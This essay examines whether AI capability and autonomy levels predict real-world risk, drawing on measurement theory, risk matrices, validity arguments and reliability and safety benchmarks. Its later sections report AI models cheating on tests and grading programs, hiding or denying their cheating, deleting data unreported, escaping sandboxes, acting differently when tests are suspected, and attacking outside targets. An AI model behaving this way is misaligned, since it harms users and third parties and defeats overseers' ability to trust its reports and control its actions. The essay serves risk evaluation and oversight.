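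Stevens stopped short of banning such averages. He wrote that most of the scales psychologists used widely and effectively were ordinal, and that averaging them often led to "fruitful results". The mean is wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal. If hotel guests rate their stay from 1 to 5, the steps may be close enough to equal for the mean to be useful. There is little reason to expect nearly equal steps between autonomy levels, because each step gives the agent a different kind of freedom.

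Some statisticians object to Stevens's categories. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use them to design statistical software ignore the classical criticisms and several decades of work on data analysis. But even without those categories, anyone who ranks the two fleets by their means has to explain why the levels should be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 rather than 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100.

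Researchers sometimes explain why they gave each level the number they did. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built a trial benchmark, or standardized test, of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They took severity grades of 0 to 3 from a clinical scale, then consulted experts and replaced the grades with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. With the original grades, one case at grade 3 would count as much as three cases at grade 1, but with the weights it counts as much as ten. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, of which 14 gave a principled justification.

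### Several attributes in one order

Agents are harder to rank when they differ in more than one respect. Suppose two database agents are tested on merges and deletions. Agent P gets 99 per cent of merges and 90 per cent of deletions right, while Agent Q gets 92 per cent of merges and 98 per cent of deletions right. Neither is better at both, so they cannot be ranked until someone decides how much each part matters. If the testers weight the parts equally, Q is ahead by 95 to 94.5. If they count merges twice, P is ahead by 96 to 94. Averaging is valid here because percentages of correct answers have a true zero and equal units. But the order depends on the weights, which a reader cannot work out from the level alone.

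In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) raises this difficulty for AI systems in general. To place systems on a single scale, we must be able to say that one of any two is at least as capable as the other, and those judgements must be consistent. A system that excels at some tasks and lags at others may break these conditions, so a single scale of capability might not exist.

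A scheme's designer can get around this with a rule. Morris and colleagues, for example, rate general AI by its performance on most tasks. Suppose a similar rule for database agents requires an agent to pass three of four tasks: searching, editing, merging and deleting. An agent that fails only at searching gets the same level as one that fails only at deleting, even though failed searches waste the staff's time and wrong deletions lose customers' records. The company would need to know which task the agent failed, but the level doesn't show that.

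A level keeps more information about a system's weaknesses if it requires minimum scores. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes an autonomy scale with "gates", including some for memory and retrieval, that a system must pass to reach a higher level. It also penalizes uneven ability, or "jaggedness". With gates, a strong result in one area cannot make up for failure in another. If a scheme had a gate for accuracy in deletion, the level would give a database company a minimum it could use. However, the scheme would need a gate for every task that can do serious damage, and its designer would have to identify those tasks in advance.

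Another option is to stop ranking systems in a single order. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "cognitive profile" of a system's strengths and weaknesses in ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, each compared with a sample of human adults. Morris, who led the paper that proposed the levels of artificial general intelligence, also co-wrote this one. A profile would show that P is weak at one thing and Q at another. It would still leave out what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how readily it takes risks. They also consider it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the work someone plans to use it for.

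### Order by level and order by risk

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank agents by autonomy, that ranking might not match their order by risk. A simple measure of risk is the expected loss, which is the average loss over a long period:

expected loss = number of actions × probability that an action does harm × cost of each harm

Suppose agent A pays a company's suppliers and needs an employee's approval for each payment. It takes 10,000 actions a day, and even with the approvals, 0.1 per cent of them do harm, at a cost of $1,000 each. Its expected loss is 10,000 × 0.001 × $1,000, or $10,000 a day. Agent B chooses pictures for the company's internal newsletter and is fully autonomous. It takes 100 actions a day, of which 0.1 per cent do harm, at a cost of $10 each. Its expected loss is 100 × 0.001 × $10, or $1 a day. B has far more autonomy than A, but its expected loss is one ten-thousandth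 as large.

Autonomy still affects risk. If the company stopped requiring approvals for A, the harmful share of its actions might rise to 0.5 per cent, and the expected loss would be $50,000 a day. A higher level may therefore mean more risk for an agent whose job stays the same, but that agent may not be riskier than a lower-level agent with a different job.

Data on real agents include similar contrasts. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate the autonomy and risk of 998,481 actions by its customers' agents, each on a scale from 1 to 10, then grouped the actions and compared the mean ratings. Routine checks on whether a computer system was running properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These groups come from a list of extremes, so they cannot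 show how autonomy and risk are related overall. A mean can also understate a group's danger. If an action rated 10 could do a thousand times as much damage as one rated 5, a group with a few 10s would be much more dangerous than its mean suggests. Anthropic warns that averages can obscure the most autonomous and risky uses.

The number of actions can matter as much as the failure rate. Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark included conversations about suicide attempts that had led to injury. In these, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5 per cent of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential burden of harm from OpenAI's model was about 14 times as large, because many more teenagers were likely to be using it. Google's model had the lowest failure rate of the three, 9.7 per cent, yet its estimated burden was about seven times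 that of Anthropic's. These estimates depend on rough assumptions about how many teenagers use each service and how often, and they do not count actual injuries. They do show that ranking models by exposure to harm can give a different order from ranking them by failure rate.

Expected loss is not a complete measure of risk either. Ten $1,000 mistakes a day have the same expected loss as one $10 million mistake every 1,000 days, but a small company might absorb the daily mistakes and go bankrupt from the large one. To judge whether a risk is acceptable, the company needs to know the worst plausible losses as well as the average.

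### Risk matrices

Many organizations rate risks with a risk matrix, a grid with frequency ratings along one side and severity ratings along the other. Each cell gives a priority, such as low, medium or high. The matrix combines ordinal ratings of two determinants of expected loss, so we might expect it to rank risks better than an autonomy level, which includes neither.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically and found that they often rank risks badly. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

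A priority matrix can lead a company to fix a smaller problem before a larger one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company calls a mistake frequent if it happens more than 50 times a year, and severe if it costs more than $500. A mistake that is neither is a low priority, a mistake that is one of the two is medium, and a mistake that is both is high. Wrong postcodes happen 60 times a year and cost $100 each, so they are a medium priority with an expected loss of $6,000 a year. Wrong merges happen 40 times a year and cost $400 each, so they are a low priority, even though their expected loss is $16,000 a year.

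In this example, the more frequent mistake is the less severe one. Cox found that when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, as here, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. This pattern is plausible with AI agents, because a sensible company automates frequent, low-stakes jobs first and watches rare, high-stakes ones more closely.

Cox showed what a risk matrix can do and what a typical one does with randomly chosen hazards. He did not measure how often matrices lead real organizations to make worse decisions, and he found little research that rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. He recommended using them with caution and explaining the judgements built into them, which would be good advice for AI levels too.

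### Valid for what?

Psychologists often want to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. They call these things constructs, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to measure. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to it. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, as a test of "safe data handling" would if it checked deletions but ignored merges. Or the scores may partly reflect something else, as when people who know history get low marks on a history exam because they read slowly.

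In Messick's view, validity is a property of how people interpret test scores and act on that interpretation, not of the test itself. A driving test might be good evidence that someone can handle a car in traffic but poor evidence that they will drive sober. It would make little sense to ask whether the test is valid without saying which conclusion we mean.

Messick uses "score" for any summary of consistent performance, so a capability level that testers assign after tests is a score. A driving automation level does not summarize performance, but a driver who infers from it that the car is safe still needs evidence for that inference.

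Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, likewise holds that we validate interpretations and uses of scores, and sets out a method for doing so. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this method to tests of machine learning models. The tester first states exactly what they want to infer from the score and under what conditions the inference would hold, then gathers evidence that those conditions are met. A more ambitious conclusion needs more evidence. For the database agent at Level 4, which stops for approval before it deletes a record, the method gives a list like this one.

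| Conclusion from "Level 4" | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent stops for approval before it deletes a record | The design documents and a test of whether it stops |
| It will do so in this company's database | The same test with the company's own data and settings |
| The approvals prevent most wrong deletions | A trial that counts how many planted errors the employee catches |
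| The remaining risk is acceptable | The rate and cost of all remaining errors, including wrong merges, compared with a stated limit |

If a vendor has good evidence for only the first two conclusions, the same level is valid as a description of the agent but invalid as a claim about its safety, because the evidence doesn't support that claim.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that using one word for both meaning and use has held back theory and practice, because support for what a score means and support for a particular use of it are incompatible concerns. On Cizek's view, the meaning of the level is well supported, but its use as a reason to skip a safety review has no defence. The company would reach the same decision under either view. Cizek's wording may be clearer for levels, since a vendor could not answer a complaint about use by saying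 that the level was accurate.

An interpretation can also change after the test is over. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that a result may pass into papers, registries and publicity, and that a validity argument does not automatically show whether the original limits still apply there. For example, a tester might write that an agent "operated at Level 4 in a trial on archived records", and this may become "a Level 4 agent" in a brochure.

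### How well AI tests measure what they name

Capability levels depend on tests, so they inherit any weakness in those tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks for large language models, drawn from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles reviewed, 78.2 per cent defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4 per cent of the articles, and the review counted fairly weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the benchmark's design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often could not tell whether a difference between two models was larger than chance would produce.

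These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also covers benchmarks in general, and the designers of a particular capability level might choose better benchmarks than average.

A test can also measure something real that differs from what its name suggests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied statistical methods that estimate a model's underlying capabilities from its scores on many benchmarks. With one common family of methods, the estimated "capability" often reflected the model's size. Larger models do better on most tests, so the effect of size can look like an ability when a method doesn't account for it. Kearns's alternative accounts for size separately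 and was better at predicting results on benchmarks that weren't used to fit it. This is encouraging for measuring capability, but the finding is about predicting some benchmark results from others and does not extend to harm in use.

Autonomy has a similar problem. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists five dimensions on which agents differ, including autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and learning. It notes that a leading agent leaderboard combines nine benchmarks, which measure specific capabilities, such as solving programming problems, instead of the components of those dimensions. The database company can learn little from an agent's success at programming about whether the agent will work without asking for help when nobody is watching.

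Tests labelled as safety tests come closer to measuring what a buyer cares about, but many cover only part of it. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81 per cent tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and 79 per cent relied mainly or solely on the proportion of passes and failures. On that measure, a wrong answer that embarrasses a company would count the same as one that injures a customer. In 68 per cent of the benchmarks, the model answered each prompt with no further conversation.

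Public benchmarks may miss some dangers altogether. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the list of model capabilities in the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6 per cent concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2 per cent concerned the reliability of its performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A model could therefore do very well on the whole collection without being tested for any of these three abilities. The analysis covers public benchmarks, so it does not rule out that AI companies test for them elsewhere.

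More detailed scoring would help only with the parts of the work that someone scores. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script. The test may check whether the script runs but not what state it leaves the computer system in. People may then conclude that the agent is competent at the whole job, although the score provides no evidence about the unchecked part.

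### What would show that levels predict risk

An ordinal scale can still predict risk. The hardness scale only ranks minerals, yet it reliably predicts which mineral will scratch another. If agents at higher autonomy levels turned out to cause larger losses, a buyer could use the level as a warning, even if its designers didn't intend it as one. Stevens's rules allow this. A researcher can treat the levels as labels and average the losses at each level in dollars, which are on a ratio scale. Relabelling Level 5 as 100 would not change the ranking of those averages.

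The reply is correct in principle, but it needs a study to support it. Researchers would have to follow many agents at work and record each one's level before they know how it performed. Two assessors should assign the levels independently, to check that the criteria give consistent results. People who do not know the levels should then count the agents' actions and the harms, and record the cost of each harm.

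The hardest part would be making a fair comparison. Companies may give the most freedom to agents whose mistakes do little harm, such as agent B, which makes newsletter pictures. In a simple survey, high autonomy could look safe because the jobs were harmless. To avoid this, the researchers could compare agents that do the same job, or have companies assign the level at random for some of the work. They should also test whether knowing the level improves a prediction based on simpler facts, such as the number of actions and the harm a typical mistake does. If it does not, a buyer would do better to ask for those facts.

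Such a study would need to be large, because harmful errors may be rare. Suppose 0.1 per cent of actions do harm at one level and 0.2 per cent at another. Researchers would need roughly 23,500 actions at each level to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, even if errors were independent. A busy agent could take that many actions in a few days, but its actions are likely to share the same faults, so the study would also need many agents.

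Researchers in medicine have tried similar checks. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) uses data from electronic health records to test whether a high score on MedQA, a set of medical questions, reflects an ability to apply medical knowledge in practice. To test Cox's warning about risk matrices, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu built a matrix for the risk from tainted blood and used data on the actual harm to examine whether its predictions would be worse than random. A study could test autonomy levels in the same way, using records of agents' mistakes.

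Anthropic's million ratings are not enough for this purpose. Claude estimated both the autonomy and the risk of each action, so a correlation between them might partly reflect how Claude makes judgements. Some of the actions may also have been simulated. The risk ratings measure how much harm an action could do, not whether it did any.

If a good study did find a strong relationship, an insurer could use levels to set initial premiums for database agents, much as car insurers use a driver's age. The insurer can tolerate errors about some agents because it covers many, but the database company has only one, which might be much worse than the average for its level. The relationship might also weaken once buyers relied on it, because vendors would have a reason to redesign their agents just enough to qualify for the level buyers prefer. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the study periodically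 on new agents.

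## What capability levels show about safety

An insurer could check autonomy levels against records of real losses. Some evidence about capability levels already exists, because testers measure both ability and misbehaviour in the same AI models. Those results are relevant to buyers, who can easily conclude that an agent better than 99 per cent of skilled clerks must also be safer than they are.

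### The Levels of AGI

The Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues first published in 2023 and have since revised, rate AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do that well. A narrow system has one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

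| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online workers doing small tasks for a computer system |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
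| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

The last column describes September 2023, and models have become far more capable since then. The definitions have hardly changed.

A percentile ranks a system against people who have the relevant skill, such as literate, fluent adults for writing in English, but it does not give the system's error rate. Suppose the best 1 per cent of clerks wrongly delete a current customer's record once in every 1,000 deletions. A database agent that only just reaches Level 4 would do the same, which is ten times the limit of one in 10,000 in the hypothetical vendor claim. If the agent also did the work of 50 clerks, it would make as many wrong deletions as 50 of the best clerks.

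A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT and similar models wrote short essays and simple programs at Level 2 but performed most other tasks, including mathematics, at Level 1, so Morris and colleagues rated them Level 1 overall. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers include a model's levels on different tasks in its documentation.

Morris and colleagues do not propose a benchmark for assigning the levels. They leave open which tasks it should include, whether some should be compulsory, and what share a system must pass. In one place they expect that share to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100, and in another they would accept a majority. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, a system could fail 499 and still qualify under the looser rule, but perhaps only 50 under the stricter one. Two laboratories could therefore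 give the same system different levels without either making a mistake.

They also argue that once a system has passed most of a broad benchmark, including new tasks that testers add, any undiscovered failures are too specialized or unusual to matter in practice. This is a reasonable standard for calling a system general but a poor one for judging safety, because rare failures can still cause harm. Suppose the database agent wrongly merges two customers' records only when they share a name and a date of birth. Such cases are rare, but when they occur, one customer receives the other's bills.

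Morris and colleagues rate a system's potential partly for safety reasons, since a laboratory should not have to release a system to find out its level. But the resulting level can be higher than the system's performance for most users would justify. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 at Level 3 because it made better pictures than most people can draw, even though it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They thought it might be only Level 2 for most users.

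### How the risks change with the level

Morris and colleagues expect some risks to shrink and others to appear at higher levels, and they do not claim that higher levels are safer. They think most risks from systems below Level 3, and from all narrow systems, come from what people do with them, by accident or on purpose. A general system at Level 3 would probably be less likely to carry out tasks incorrectly. But it would be good enough to replace workers in many industries, so it could cause job losses and economic disruption.

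They place most of the worry about extreme risks at Levels 4 and 5. An AI that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them to reach a goal they had specified badly. Moving up the levels too quickly is also a risk, because the first country to build a Level 5 general system might gain a military advantage before diplomacy or regulation could catch up.

These are forecasts that Morris and colleagues made when no general system had reached even Level 2, and they call for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level. They also warn that the order in which a system gains its skills may matter. A system that learned a lot of chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous, but no one could tell from its overall level which skill came first.

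Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff its own five-stage scale: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate, agents that act for a user over several days, innovators that help with invention, and organizations, or AI that can do a whole organization's work. The stages describe kinds of work and include no error rates. The third stage also depends on how long someone lets the AI act alone, which Morris and colleagues place on a separate autonomy scale.

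### Ten abilities in place of one level

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cognitive profile that starts with eight basic abilities: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and holding back an impulse). Two more abilities, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

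Testers would give the system many tasks for each ability, using private questions that it could not have seen in training. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of people. The profile would show the percentage of those people the system beat at each ability. An independent third party would audit the tasks and the results.

Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, compares a system with skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A chess player who beats 90 per cent of adults may still lose to most members of a chess club. A vendor that advertises "the 99th percentile" therefore has to say which group its system was compared with.

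Burnell and colleagues expect that a system will struggle with at least some real-world work if it falls below the human median in even one ability. They want testers to report the uncertainty of every score and to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. A profile, like an autonomy certificate, may therefore go out of date when the vendor adds a tool.

So far, the published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and good tests do not yet exist for all ten abilities. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the areas with the largest gaps, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. Metacognition and executive functions matter a good deal for safety because they affect whether an agent left alone with a company's database can tell when it is probably wrong and stop itself from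 doing something rash.

### Accuracy and reliability

If its job stays the same, a more capable agent should make fewer mistakes. That lowers the probability that an action does harm, which is one of the three factors in the expected loss. But a company may respond by giving the agent more work, which raises the number of actions, or more important work, which makes each mistake more harmful. The expected loss could therefore rise or fall.

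Even the fall in mistakes may be smaller than it appears from test scores. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite this as one of several cases in which an agent that had looked capable in internal assessments failed in use. The researchers tested whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate.

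Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. Rabanser's team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

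Each agent tried every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random with a probability of 20 per cent, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were. From the results they calculated 12 measures of reliability in four groups:

- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing each time
- robustness, or how well it copes with changes and faults
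- predictability, or whether its confidence matches its success
- safety, which they use in the narrow sense of how often it breaks set rules and how bad the results are

One measure of an agent's consistency scores each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and averages the scores over all tasks. Suppose database agent R succeeds every time at four kinds of clean-up and fails every time at a fifth, while agent S succeeds at each of the five kinds in four attempts out of five. Both are 80 per cent accurate, but R scores 1 for consistency and S scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. A company can avoid R's errors by not giving it the fifth kind of job, but it can't know in advance which of S's jobs will go wrong.

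An agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways and vary between them. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying their own wrong answers, and some of the latest were worse.

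The safety results were more favourable to capable models. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules, and the most capable model from each company did best. The rules covered unauthorized changes, correct payments, identity checks and customers' attempts to get round the airline's policy. Every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

This is the best evidence here that more capable agents are safer, but it does not show that capability is the cause. Rabanser and colleagues think the uneven progress suggests developers deliberately trained for safety and accurate confidence. The violations also come from only 26 simulated tasks and were identified by another AI model. On both benchmarks, the researchers tried only one version of the software that connects a model to its tools, and results might differ with another.

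Rabanser and colleagues' safety score also has a limit. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that commits a severe violation (weight 1) in 1 per cent of its tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a minor violation (weight 0.25) in 4 per cent. A bank might accept the second agent and refuse the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but the safety score partly hides them too.

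Greater capability guarantees reliability only when an agent never fails and is therefore perfectly consistent. An agent that fails even rarely can still make many mistakes if it takes enough actions. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the database agent would make about 30 mistakes in 30,000 deletions, whereas the vendor's claim implies fewer than three.

### Equal capability and unequal cheating

An agent can do harm by making mistakes, but also by reaching its goal in a way its user would not have allowed. One example is reward hacking, in which the agent gets credit for a task without properly doing it, such as by tampering with the program that grades its work.

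Two leading models with about the same general capability cheated at different rates in tests. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

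If these rates are accurate, a buyer who knew only that the two models were equally capable would have missed a fivefold difference in cheating. The true difference could be smaller or larger. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same 4.1 per cent average as Fable 5.2. If the interval for Fable 5.2 is similar, its true rate could be from about one and a half to ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent, which is also uncertain.

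The rate also doesn't show how much harm the cheating did. In one run, a tester asked an agent to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report doing so. Fooling a marking program might harm nobody outside the test. Each would count as one run with cheating, though the database company would care far more about the deletion.

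Among the 20 models that Gray Swan tested for cheating, more capable models tended to cheat less. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models lead Epoch AI's index, made the seven models that cheated least. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. However, models from one developer share many training methods, so the pattern may reflect who trained them and how.

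An earlier British test supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested on cybersecurity tasks had tried to cheat. *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 60 of 475 runs and its predecessor GPT-5.5 in 54, a difference that could easily be chance. AISI thought cheating depended largely on how developers trained a model, not only on its capability. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked, so a buyer could not have found out simply by asking the agent.

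A model can also do well on one hazard and badly on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A company whose agent mostly reads emails from strangers might reasonably give that result more weight than the cheating rate. Cheating is probably the greater concern for the database agent, which reads no email.

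Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it an interest in good relations with some of the companies it ranks. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also keeps the questions secret so developers cannot train models on them.

### From one version to the next

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 appears to be both more capable and safer than earlier versions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it is better at finding security flaws and less likely to leave its sandbox, an isolated environment in which testers confine an agent. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted the scenarios in which the model used passwords, access keys or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for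 the earlier Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

That is a large improvement in this test, but it does not show that greater capability caused it, because Anthropic changed more than the model's capability between versions. To separate the causes, researchers would need to vary capability while keeping safety training the same, or the other way round.

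The 3.1 per cent figure also cannot be read as a rate for ordinary use. Testers had made the sandbox easy to escape, and a well-built one might stop nearly all the attempts. But Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If the model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, the rate in ordinary use may be higher.

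Even with a true escape rate, the total risk would also depend on how many tasks a company gave the model and how serious each escape was. Mythos 5.2's escapes might be more serious because it is better at finding flaws to exploit.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of change in the other direction. Before its release, AISI tested in cybersecurity simulations whether it would make supply-chain attacks on targets outside the task. A supply-chain attack reaches victims through software they rely on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. For instance, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off OpenAI's separate filters for blocking such activity, so the test measured what the model attempts without them. Customers who use the model with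 the filters on may face a lower risk.

This result and Gray Swan's 0.8 per cent come from tests that used different versions of the model and looked for different behaviour, so comparing them does not show that OpenAI fixed the problem in GPT-6.2 Astra. A model could be honest about clearing storage space and still attack outsiders during a hacking exercise.

Misbehaviour can raise a model's measured capability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports on 22 models that the security company Dreadnode tested on 23 hacking tasks. When they were not told to avoid cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answers from the testing system. Cheating inflated at least one model's score as much as fivefold. If a developer assigned capability levels from raw scores, a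 model could reach a higher level by cheating, even though cheating makes it less trustworthy.

The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more after at least one version of the instructions. An evaluator who wants to know a model's real ability still has to read the records of what it did.

### Possible hazards and the tests they call for

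A capability result is most useful when it shows that a new kind of harm has become possible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the scoring program, according to Faisal. An agent that is bad at hacking might be just as inclined to cheat, but it could not carry out such an attack. OpenAI could not have predicted the attack from high scores on hacking tests, but those scores were a reason to check the sandbox and test how the agents behaved near its limits.

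For this purpose, the result has to be about a specific ability, because a low overall level does not rule out a dangerous skill. In Morris and colleagues' framework, a general system can be much better at some tasks than at most others, so a model at Level 1 overall could be at Level 3 in chemistry. Morris and colleagues lean towards including dangerous abilities in a benchmark because most of them also have good uses, but they warn that malicious people could use a public test to improve their own models.

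A company could turn results for the database agent into a list of further tests like this one.

| What the agent can now do | What could now go wrong | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Write programs as well as a skilled programmer | It gets round the settings that limit its access | Whether it does so in a copy of the system with a planted weakness |
| Find security flaws | It attacks systems that have nothing to do with its job | What it does when a task is impossible within the rules |
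| Argue persuasively | It talks an employee into approving a wrong deletion | How many planted errors employees catch after reading its reasons |
| Work for hours without help | Small errors build up before anyone looks | The error rate over whole jobs, each repeated several times |

The second test has a precedent in AISI's work. A configuration mistake made one of its cybersecurity tasks impossible to solve. 茄子 reports that a model kept trying, and wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

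AI companies apply similar reasoning when they set capability thresholds in their safety policies, requiring stronger safeguards once a model gains a dangerous ability. The database company can do the same on a small scale. Suppose the vendor replaces the agent's model, which was at Level 3 in programming, with one at Level 4. The 30,000 trial deletions were evidence about the old model, so the vendor has to run them again. The new model may also be good enough to bypass the setting that stops the agent from emptying the customer table. The company may have had no reason to test for a bypass with the old model.

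## What autonomy levels describe

"Autonomy" can mean what an agent is allowed to do, what it is able to do, what its vendor designed it to do, or how much it actually does alone once staff have worked with it for a few months. The setting that stops the database agent from emptying the customer table limits what the agent is allowed to do, but not what it is able to do. Published autonomy scales differ in which of these four things they rank, so one agent can have several correct levels at the same time.

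### Four meanings of autonomy

Suppose the vendor tests the agent on a copy of the database, with every approval step turned off. If the agent finishes the whole clean-up without help, it *could* work alone. But the vendor *designed* the product to stop for an employee's approval before each deletion. The company that buys it *permits* it to run only during office hours. In the third month, the employee who approves the deletions clicks a "don't ask again" button. *In use*, the agent now deletes records without stopping for approval.

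All four descriptions can be true at once, and different people can change them. The vendor changes what the agent could do by giving it a better model, and changes the design by rewriting the software around the model. A manager can change what the company permits by sending a memo, and the employee changed what happens in practice with one click.

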